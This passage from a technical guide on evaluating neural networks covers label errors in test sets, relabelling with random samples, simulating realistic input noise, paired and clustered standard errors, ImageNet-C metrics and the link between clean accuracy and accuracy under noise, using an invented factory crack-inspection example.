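Bernhardt and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind. They gave wrong labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 photographs in their training and validation sets, with the chance of each mistake depending on the image. They compared a network that had first learned from unlabelled images with one trained by co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each picks out probably correct examples for the other.

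| Network | Accuracy on noisy validation labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained first without labels | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

The network that was 4.1 points worse scored 0.6 points higher on the noisy labels. This difference could easily be chance, but the noisy labels at least concealed the other network's substantial advantage.

### Noisy validation labels in practice

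Neural networks have often done better than the theory guarantees. Toner and Storkey compared early stopping on noisy and on correctly labelled validation sets, using ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. The noisy validation set did as well in 93% of settings, meaning that its average test accuracy was higher or that the two results overlapped given the spread between runs. This criterion is lenient enough to count 53.93% with noisy validation labels as a match for 75.10% with correct ones, because the three runs with noisy labels had a standard deviation of 28 points.

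Toner and Storkey's experiment with decision trees shows that noisy validation labels can lead to a poor choice of model. They swapped 42% of the labels between pairs of classes, and the tree depth that looked best on noisy validation labels was 18 points less accurate than the best depth. A neural network trained on the same data reached its highest accuracy on noisy and clean labels at almost the same epoch. Toner and Storkey acknowledge that their theory does not explain why the network did so much better.

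Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested the same question on seven medical datasets, with plain training and ten methods designed for noisy labels. They reported three test accuracies for each:

- The best accuracy of any epoch, which developers can find only by choosing on the test set.
- The accuracy at the epoch with the highest score on the noisy validation set, which is the choice developers can make in practice.
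- The average accuracy over the last five epochs.

These are some of their results for plain training. PathMNIST contains images of tissue from bowel cancer slides, DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain photographs of the retina, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Label noise | Best epoch | Chosen on noisy validation set | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 20%, random | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
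| PathMNIST | 50%, random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST | 50%, dependent on the image | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| DRTiD | Real | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ | Real | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| CheXpert | Real | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

In the second row, where half of the labels were wrong, the network reached nearly 94% accuracy and then lost over 40 points as it memorized the wrong labels. Using the noisy validation set to choose the epoch kept accuracy within one point of the best.

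Validation labels cannot make training succeed once the correct label is no longer the most common one within a class. If 90% of labels in a nine-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong label appears on 11.25% of a class's examples and the correct label on 10%. At 90% random noise on PathMNIST, the best epoch of plain training reached only 13.4% accuracy.

Real label noise gave less reassuring results. On CheXpert, whose training labels came from a program that reads radiology reports, the epoch chosen on noisy validation labels scored 8.8 points below the best epoch and slightly below the last ones. The chosen epoch scored below the last ones in 13 of the 33 combinations of training method and real dataset, though many of these differences were small enough to be chance. Uneven class sizes may have contributed. Methods designed for noisy labels were not reliably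 better, since plain training had the highest accuracy at the chosen epoch on DRTiD. Some of the benchmark's entries list a higher accuracy for the chosen epoch than for the best epoch, which is impossible by definition, so small differences deserve little weight.

### Errors in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for label errors in ten widely used test sets. Their method had three steps:

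1. A network predicted class probabilities for every test example, without having trained on that example's label.
2. An algorithm called confident learning used these predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong. It flagged that number of examples, starting with those where another class most clearly beat the given label.
3. Five paid online workers looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label.

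| Test set | Flagged examples | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |

The ten test sets had an average label error rate of 3.3%. Removing or correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. Northcutt and colleagues also ranked the models on only the mislabelled images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. When they used the corrected labels for these images, the large network NASNet dropped from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that large networks may learn systematic label errors more thoroughly than small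 ones.

The way these images were selected may exaggerate the effect. A ResNet-50 flagged them, and each corrected label was the alternative its predictions suggested, which probably favours other ResNets. But the concern remains for datasets with more errors. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of such images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

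*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, found many more errors in ImageNet. Seven trained annotators marked every immediately noticeable object in all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images contained objects from several classes, and 3.8% contained none from any ImageNet class. With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet labels, but by 5–6% for large language models that also accept images. The first group may have gained less because it had learned some of the original labels' mistakes. Part of both increases comes from a more generous scoring rule, which accepts any valid label for an image with several objects.

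The estimate of $\eta$ also depends on who relabels the data and what rule they use. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same images. The share of labels judged wrong was 11.1% in the new annotations and 15.7% in the older ones, and the two sets agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images.

Language model benchmarks have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that an audit of Arabic benchmarks removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks, and translated benchmarks were especially prone to errors because translation can change the right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the models' ability and the questions' properties. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled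 or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. The 3% figure matters because many audits never check unflagged questions.

Correcting the labels can also change how models rank. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in an image. In one version of the benchmark, about half of the models' apparent false "yes" answers were due to label errors. The models' ranking shifted noticeably after the correction, although ranking them by correct "yes" answers alone, or by false ones alone, gave roughly the same order as before. For systems that translate questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction.

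### Why checking only the apparent errors is not enough

Developers who look through their network's errors often notice wrong labels and fix them. This is useful, but it can only improve the score, because nobody looks at the photographs where the network's answer matches a wrong label.

Guo gives a formula for how many wrong labels such a check can find. Let $f$ be the share of images that the network appears to misclassify, $\theta$ the share of wrong labels among them, and $c$ the share of all wrong labels that the check finds. Then

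$$\theta = \frac{\eta c}{f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{\theta f}{\eta}.$$

A ResNet-50 appears to misclassify about a quarter of the ImageNet images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. With $\eta = 11.1\%$, $c$ is about 63%, so checking only the apparent errors would miss more than a third of the wrong labels. The 28% would greatly overestimate $\eta$, because apparent errors are much more likely than other images to have wrong labels. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers get wrong, 61% have a wrong label.

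Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including some that Northcutt and colleagues' search for label problems had flagged and some that it had not. They found label problems in 16% of the unflagged images, which raised the estimated rate of label problems in ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of these problem images contained both the labeled class and another class. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clear alternative label.

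The remedy is to relabel a random sample of the remaining images as well. If $r$ is the share of wrong labels among images where the network agrees with the label, then with two classes

$$\eta = f\theta + (1-f)r, \qquad E = f(1-\theta) + (1-f)r.$$

Neither equation assumes that the label errors are independent of the network's errors. For the two networks in the hairline-crack example, they give:

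| Network | $f$ | $\theta$ | $r$ | Error after fixing only apparent errors | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the inspectors | 2% | 0% | 2.04% | 2% | 4% |
| Recognizes the cracks | 5% | 40% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

A factory that checked only the copying network's errors would find no wrong labels. Checking every photograph that either network appears to misclassify would expose the mislabelled cracks. *Jais 3* used this method with several models, reviewing any question that at least one of them failed. If every network has learned the same mistake, only the random sample can reveal it.

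### Relabelling the test set

With only 500 test parts, the factory can have fresh inspectors examine all of them again. For a much larger test set, the developers can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of parts, and add all parts on which any of the networks appears to make an error. The sample should consist of parts and not photographs, because the ten photographs of a part share one label.
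2. Mix the two groups and give them to at least two inspectors who see neither the old label nor any network's answer. Inspectors need the option "cannot tell", and a third person can settle disagreements.
3. Calculate $\theta$ from the apparent errors and $r$ from the sampled photographs on which the network agrees with the label. Combine them into $\eta$ and $E$ with the two equations above.
4. Report the error against the original labels and the corrected error side by side, with $\eta$, the number of relabelled parts and the rule for unclear cases.

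The random sample must be large enough to find rare labeling mistakes. If none of 300 randomly chosen parts on which the network agrees with the label has a wrong label, $r$ could still be as high as 1.2%. The true error could then be more than a percentage point above the corrected score.

Cleaning the labels takes less work if the examples most likely to be mislabeled are checked first. In simulations by Bernhardt and colleagues, making 90% of the labels in a chest X-ray dataset correct took about a third as many new labels when an ordinary network ranked the examples as when they were chosen at random. Examples ranked this way cannot replace the random sample for estimating $\eta$, because they would make the estimate too high.

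A model can help check labels, but it should not do the relabelling alone. In a case study by Volkov and colleagues, labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, differed from those of trained annotators on a set of difficult images. The annotators accepted the model's suggestion or added it to their own labels in about half of the cases. In Guo's audit of ImageNet-A, another image benchmark, a human annotator who could not see the old labels estimated that 10% were wrong, while the estimate from two models used as judges was 4%.

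## Adding noise to the test data

The factory has so far scored its network only on the photographs that its camera happened to take. To learn how the network copes with grain, the developers have to add grain to the test photographs, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. A sound test goes like this:

1. Measure the noise that the network will meet in use.
2. Choose the kinds of noise and several severities of each, from none to somewhat worse than the worst expected.
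3. Check at each severity that people can still give the right answer.
4. Add the noise to every test photograph, and score the network on both versions.
5. Repeat this with fresh draws of the noise.
6. Report the error at each severity as a curve or table, along with any average.

### Matching the noise on the line

To measure grain, the developers can leave one part under the camera and photograph it many times. Nothing in the scene changes, so any variation in a pixel from shot to shot is noise. Suppose a typical pixel has a standard deviation of 6 grey levels under normal lamps and 10 under the dimmest ones, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The test photographs already contain noise with a standard deviation of 6. Because the variances of independent noise add, the developers should add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2-6^2} = 8$ grey levels to bring the total to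 10.

They also have to add the noise at the right point. If the factory's software shrinks each photograph by averaging blocks of four pixels, the noise must go in before that step, because real noise comes from the camera. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the same noise added after the shrinking would be twice as strong as the real noise.

Real grain may differ from Gaussian noise in other ways. Shot noise is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones, and dim lamps reduce contrast as well as adding grain. The developers should photograph some of the test parts again under dim lamps. If the network makes many more errors on those photographs than on the simulated ones, the simulation leaves out something that causes errors.

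The same noise setting can also affect different photographs very differently. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that brightening hides the objects in a bright image but reveals them in a dark one. They therefore use a standard image-quality formula to estimate how much visual information each altered image has lost, and measure severity from 0 (nothing lost) to 1 (everything lost). They draw the settings at random, group the altered images by measured severity and plot accuracy against it. The area under the smoothed curve is the average accuracy if every degree of visible damage is equally common. A factory that expects mostly mild grain could give the mild end more weight.

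By this measure, the five preset levels of ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's noise benchmark, cover only a small part of the visible range for some corruptions. The quality formula works only for changes to pixel values, not for shifts or rotations.

### Checking that people can still see the answer

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls common corruptions "safe" because they leave the right answer unchanged, even when they change the pixels a lot. But heavy noise can make that answer impossible for anyone to recognize. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing".

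Shen and colleagues checked this with 7,718 online participants and 14 kinds of corruption. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 classes. Nobody saw the same original image twice, because a person who remembers the clean version can recognize the noisy one. The short exposure makes the comparison with networks fairer, but the results underestimate what a factory inspector can see with more time.

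Different types of noise affected the participants in similar ways, but the networks of the time reacted differently to each type. Developers can therefore save some effort by testing people on one type of noise and assuming similar results for others that look alike, but they still have to test the network on each type.

The factory's inspectors might judge a few hundred noisy photographs at each severity, with these invented results:

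| Added grain (grey levels) | Inspectors' error | Network's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 2% | 9% |
| 16 | 6% | 21% |
| 32 | 30% | 42% |

At 8 grey levels, the noise strength on the dimmest days, the photographs clearly still show whether there is a crack, so a better network could probably do better. At 32, the inspectors often fail too, and much of the network's error may come from cracks hidden by the grain. Those errors still cost the factory money, but a new lamp is more likely to fix them than a new network. A single average over the five rows would hide this difference between the noise levels.

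### The paired difference

In this invented example, adding 8 grey levels of grain makes 270 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Errors rise from 200 to 450, or from 4% to 9%. The noise changes 5.6% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so the wrong answers are less stable, as expected.

Because the same photographs appear in both conditions, the developers can compute the difference for each one. Let $d_i$ be 1 if noise spoils the answer on photograph $i$, $-1$ if noise repairs it and 0 if nothing changes. The average $\bar{d}$ is $(270-20)/5000$, or 5 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired difference for two language models that answer the same questions, and the calculation is the same for one network in two conditions:

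$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar{d})^2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.058-0.05^2}{5000}} \approx 0.0033.$$

The 0.058 is the share of photographs on which anything changed, 290 out of 5,000. The standard error is 0.33 points, so the 95% interval is 5 plus or minus 0.65 points. If the developers had added noise to a different set of 5,000 photographs, the standard error would have been 0.49 points, and they would have needed more than twice as many photographs to get the same precision.

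This calculation still treats the ten photographs of each part as independent. Miller's version for grouped data first adds up the deviations within each group $c$, here a part, and only then squares them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i-\bar{d})\Bigr)^2}.$$

A part on which noise spoils four of the ten answers contributes $(4 - 0.5)^2 = 12.25$ to the outer sum. Without grouping, its ten photographs would contribute only about 3.6. If the differences within a part have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows to 0.64 points, and the interval becomes 5 plus or minus 1.3 points. The effect of the noise is still clear, but a 1-point difference between two networks might not be. The correction can be even larger on real data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage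 raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the alternative of fitting a statistical model that gives each group its own random offset. This method assumes that any two photographs of a part are equally correlated. If the two methods give clearly different standard errors, that assumption is probably wrong, perhaps because the lamps flickered halfway through each series of ten.

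To find out whether noise harms one network more than another, the developers can compute $d_i$ for each network on the same noisy photographs, subtract one network's $d_i$ from the other's for each photograph, and apply the same formulas to the differences.

### Why more draws do not replace more photographs

Making another noisy copy of a photograph is much easier than photographing and inspecting another part, but 100 noisy copies of each test photograph should not be treated as half a million separate examples.

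The variance of the noisy score has two sources. Photographs differ in how often the network gets them wrong under noise, and the result on any one photograph varies from draw to draw. Write $V_{\text{photo}}$ for the variance between photographs and $V_{\text{draw}}$ for the average variance between draws on the same photograph. With $n$ independent photographs and $K$ independent draws for each,

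$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{photo}} + \frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{K}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. Suppose 5% of the factory's photographs are always wrong under noise, 10% are wrong in two draws out of five, and the rest are always right. The noisy error is then $5\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 9\%$, with $V_{\text{photo}} = 0.0579$ and $V_{\text{draw}} = 0.0240$. Leaving aside the grouping by part, the standard errors are:

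| Photographs | Draws per photograph | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.29 |

Doubling the number of photographs reduces the standard error much more than a hundredfold increase in the number of draws. Developers who counted the 100 copies of each photograph as independent photographs would report a standard error of 0.04 points, less than an eighth of the correct value. They should first average the results over the draws for each photograph, then calculate the standard error from the 5,000 averages.

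How much extra draws help depends on the two variances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, the variation between answers was usually larger than the variation between questions, so averaging over repeated answers helped a lot. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, averaging reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

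Something similar could happen when the factory compares two similar networks under noise. Mostly the same photographs will be hard for both networks, so the paired difference will vary less between photographs, but most of the variance between draws will remain. A few draws per photograph are enough to estimate both variances, and the developers can then decide whether more draws are worth the computing time.

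### Sound, tables, text and weights

The same procedure works for other inputs, with a different measure of severity. For sound, developers usually mix the recording with background noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power of the speech}}{\text{power of the noise}} \text{ decibels}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal. If the developers also add noise in training, they should divide the noise recordings between the sets as carefully as the speech. Otherwise the network may do well on the test only because it has learned to ignore the noise of a particular café in the training data.

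For tables, Levene and Harris scale the noise to each numeric column. At a strength of $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation one tenth of the column's. They round the results in whole-number columns and leave categories such as sex unchanged, because changing them would describe a different person. They also vary the share of values that receive noise, from a quarter to all.

For text, severity can be the share of characters with a typing error, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two characters. The human check is especially important here because a single swap can turn "15 mg" into "51 mg", and the original label may then be wrong.

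Noise in the weights needs a different test design, because one draw of the noise affects every input at once. This is why Jacobson and colleagues found a 3-point spread in accuracy between draws at a noise strength of 0.03. If the noise had changed each answer independently, the spread over 10,000 test images would have been below half a point. Testing on more images would not reduce the rest of the spread. Each draw also represents a separate analogue chip, and a customer who buys one chip gets that chip's accuracy, not the average. Developers should therefore report the spread between draws as a result, separately from the spread between training runs.

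The size and shape of the noise depend on the hardware. In simulations of two memory technologies, a normally trained network kept its full accuracy of 79.3% on one but fell to 65.6% on the other. The simulated errors depended on the value of each weight, and simple Gaussian noise does not reproduce that dependence. A Gaussian test is fine for comparing training methods, but developers should test with errors measured on the actual device before shipping a product.

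Clean accuracy kept rising until the end of training, but accuracy under weight noise peaked earlier and then declined, so early stopping on clean validation data would stop too late. Training with slightly stronger noise than in the test also worked better than matching the test strength. At a test strength of 0.07, accuracy was 61.4% with slightly stronger training noise, 59.4% with matching noise, and 47.1% with no training noise. The difference between the first two figures may be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared at all four strengths.

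### How ImageNet-C measures noisy error

Developers can compare their network with others on ImageNet-C, a standard noise test that applies 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the whole set. Where possible, the corruption varies between images. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

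Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these 15 types, though training data has since included many similar corruptions. They supply four more types for validation, one from each group. Developers can then, for example, tune on speckle noise and keep Gaussian noise for the final test. The factory could do the same by tuning on grain and keeping blur for the test.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Its corruption error is

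$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise is 88.6%, so a network with a corruption error of 80% for that type misclassifies about 71% of the images. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors.

The relative corruption error measures the increase over clean error instead:

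$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\bigr)}.$$

The two measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Clean error | Average error under noise | Increase (points) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 40 | 100% | 100% |
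| Network A | 30% | 60% | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| Network B | 10% | 50% | 40 | 62.5% | 100% |

Network B makes fewer errors than A both with and without noise, but noise raises its error rate by 10 points more. It gets more answers right without noise, so noise can turn more of them into errors. Among real networks, ResNet-50 similarly has a lower mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7% against 84.7%) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0% against 103.9%).

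The error under noise is a better guide to choosing a network than the increase in error that noise causes. A network that gives the same answer to every image has a relative corruption error of zero, because noise cannot increase its error. The relative measure is more useful to researchers, who may want to know whether a new design resists noise or is simply more accurate overall.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also makes a lost point count more for some corruptions than for others. AlexNet loses 45.1 points under Gaussian noise but only 17.2 under JPEG compression, so in the relative mCE a point lost to compression counts 2.6 times as much as a point lost to Gaussian noise. Nobody chose this weighting for its practical importance. The averages also give each corruption type's score equal weight, although a factory's cameras may produce grainy images every week and never photograph snow.

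A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability with sequences of more than 30 slightly altered versions of an image. Its flip probability is the fraction of comparisons in which the network's answer differs between two images. For noise, the benchmark compares each altered version with the clean image. For gradual changes such as a slow tilt, it compares each image with the one before it. If the answer changes at the 11th of 31 images and then stays the same, comparing with the first image gives 21 flips out of 30, while comparing with the previous image gives only one. As with corruption error, dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives a standardized measure, the flip rate.

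### A bound that holds for most noise draws

An average over noise draws leaves open how bad an unlucky draw can be. Levene and Harris propose an upper bound for this. They work mainly with networks that predict a number, and measure the mean squared error on a data set after adding noise $\varepsilon$ to the inputs:

$$\text{MSE}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i+\varepsilon_i)\bigr)^2.$$

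This value changes with every draw of the noise. Their measure $\rho$ is the smallest bound that it stays under in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of draws:

$$\rho(\sigma,\alpha) = \min\bigl\{\theta : P(\text{MSE}_\varepsilon \le \theta) \ge 1-\alpha\bigr\}.$$

With the developers' choice of $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th percentile of the error over noise draws. They can estimate it by simulation, without knowing the network's internals. They add fresh noise to the whole data set, compute the mean squared error, and repeat this many times. With 1,000 draws, they sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 950th. If each draw is slow, they can use only 59 draws and take the largest result, which is at or above the true bound with about 95% probability.

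Levene and Harris repeated the estimate for noise strengths $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They divided each bound by the error without noise and plotted the ratio against $\sigma$, calling the result a robustness curve. The table gives the noise strength at which a fitted curve reaches 2 when noise is added to all numeric inputs. For the three classification tasks, they used the Brier score instead of the mean squared error.

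| Data set | Task | Tested on | $\sigma$ at which the bound is double the clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | Predict a rate | Training data | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination | Predict a rate | Training data | 0.073 |
| MNIST | Recognize digits | Held-out data | 0.153 |
| Breast cancer | Diagnose | Held-out data | 0.303 |
| Heart disease | Diagnose | Held-out data | Above 1 (ratio 1.94 at $\sigma = 1$) |

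The first two rows deserve little weight. Each of those data sets has only 31 examples, so Levene and Harris tested the networks on their training data and present the results as a proof of concept. Error on training data is usually lower than on new data, and dividing by an error that is too low exaggerates the effect of noise. The noise is also hard to interpret. The only input for cancer deaths is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020, and a noise strength of 0.055 shifts it by about half a year, which is unlikely to happen in practice.

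Levene and Harris also calculate an index for comparing data sets, after rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1. The index ranks cancer deaths as the most robust of the five data sets and heart disease as the fourth. But at $\sigma = 1$ the fitted curve for cancer deaths is more than 90 times its clean error, while the curve for heart disease is less than twice its clean error. The original curve is a better guide for most purposes, because rescaling removes the size of the increase and leaves only how early or late the curve rises towards its own ceiling.

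The factory can use the same kind of bound for its error rate by counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. In the example with $V_{\text{draw}} = 0.0240$, the noisy error has a standard deviation of 0.22 points between draws, so the bound is about 9.4%. This accounts only for random variation in the noise on these 5,000 photographs. New photographs add more variation, and even ignoring the grouping by part, the 95% interval from a single draw is about 0.8 points either way. The bound therefore does not mean that the error on new parts will almost certainly stay below 9.4%. It also applies to the average over all the photographs in a draw, so it does not limit the network's error on one type of part.

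### Rare noise hidden in an average

Reporting one number for all conditions can hide a complete failure. Suppose the network's clean error is 4%, and compare two invented factories:

| | Share of noisy photographs | Error on noisy photographs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 | 10% | 9% | $0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 9\% = 4.50\%$ |
| Factory 2 | 1% | 50% | $0.99 \times 4\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 4.46\%$ |

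Factory 2 has the better overall score, although the network does no better than chance on its noisy photographs. If all the noise occurs on a few dark mornings, the line will misjudge half the parts it handles then. Neither overall score would look suspicious, because both are well within the margin of error of about one point around the factory's 4%.

A larger random sample is an inefficient way to find this problem. Among 5,000 photographs from Factory 2, only 50 would be noisy. If the network got 25 of those wrong, the exact 95% confidence interval for its error rate on noisy photographs would run from 36% to 64%. That interval assumes the 50 photographs are independent. If they show only five parts, ten times each, they provide very little information about the error rate.

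The factory should instead add the rare noise to all 5,000 test photographs and then calculate the overall error from the expected shares. The noisy error then has a margin of about 2.7 points, even with a correlation of 0.3 within parts. This works only if the developers know about the noise and can imitate it. If a rare camera fault produces patterns that nobody can simulate well, the developers need to collect photographs from that camera on purpose.

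Benchmark averages have the same weakness. A network with 20% error on 14 types of corruption and 95% on a fifteenth has an average error of 25%, the same as a network with 25% error on every type. If the fifteenth type is the grain on the factory's line, only the second network is useful there.

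## Whether low error on clean data predicts low error under noise

When networks differ widely in quality, the one with the lower error on clean data usually also makes fewer errors under noise. Among networks with nearly equal clean error, the small differences have often not predicted which network does better under noise.

### ImageNet-C results by network

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich scored the following networks, none of which had been trained on the benchmark's corruptions. Mean corruption error compares a network's error on corrupted images with AlexNet's. The relative version compares how much each network's error rises from clean to corrupted images.

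| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
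| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The first two columns of numbers have a correlation of 0.91. Anyone choosing between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 for a noisy camera could have relied on clean error alone.

Clean error is a less reliable predictor of error under noise for models in neighbouring rows. VGG-19's clean error is 2.6 points lower than ResNet-18's, but ResNet-18 does better on 13 of the 15 corruption types. The gap is largest for pixelation, where ResNet-18 misclassifies about 57% of images and VGG-19 about 73%. DenseNet-121 also has a lower error than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, despite a higher clean error.

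From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by 19.6 points and average error on corrupted images fell by about 18, from 79% to 61%. Corruption therefore added about 35 points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's, as the last column shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better accuracy explains most of the improvement under corruption up to ResNet-50. Corruption also added less error to the DenseNets and ResNeXts, so their improvement went beyond better clean accuracy.

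### Accuracy on the line

Eleven networks are too few to establish a rule. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each network's accuracy on the standard test images against its accuracy on a shifted set, scaling both axes so that a percentage point near 100% takes up more space than one near 50%. They fitted a straight line to the 78 networks trained only on the standard data, with no special training for robustness.

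The line accounted for almost all the variation between networks on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding). On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, $r^2$ was 0.95.

The line also gives a way to measure robustness separately from accuracy. Write $\text{acc}_1(f)$ for a network's standard accuracy, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted images, and $\beta$ for the accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

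$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose network A's accuracy falls from 80% on clean data to 75% under noise, and network B's falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 68% for A and 78% for B, A has an effective robustness of 7 points and B of −2. The factory should still prefer B because it is more accurate under noise. Like relative corruption error, this measure is better suited to judging training methods than to choosing a network.

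Few training methods raised effective robustness (accuracy above that predicted from the original test set) on rebuilt or newly collected test sets. Most of the networks well above their predicted accuracy were trained on far more data, and they gained only one or two percentage points on ImageNetV2. One network trained on 300 million images was slightly below its predicted accuracy.

Several methods produced high effective robustness to artificial corruptions, but this had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A network that performs unusually well on simulated grain may therefore have no advantage on photographs that differ in other ways, such as a new background or a new batch of parts. This is another reason for the factory to rephotograph some parts under dim lamps.

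Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They used the $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ scale, on which equally harder images lower every network's score by the same amount. These are some of their results, where $R^2$ is the share of variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for:

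| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For fog, changing the settings, the number of epochs or the amount of training data moved networks' errors on clean and foggy photographs along the same line. Tuning such a network to lower its error on clean photographs therefore also lowered its error on foggy ones.

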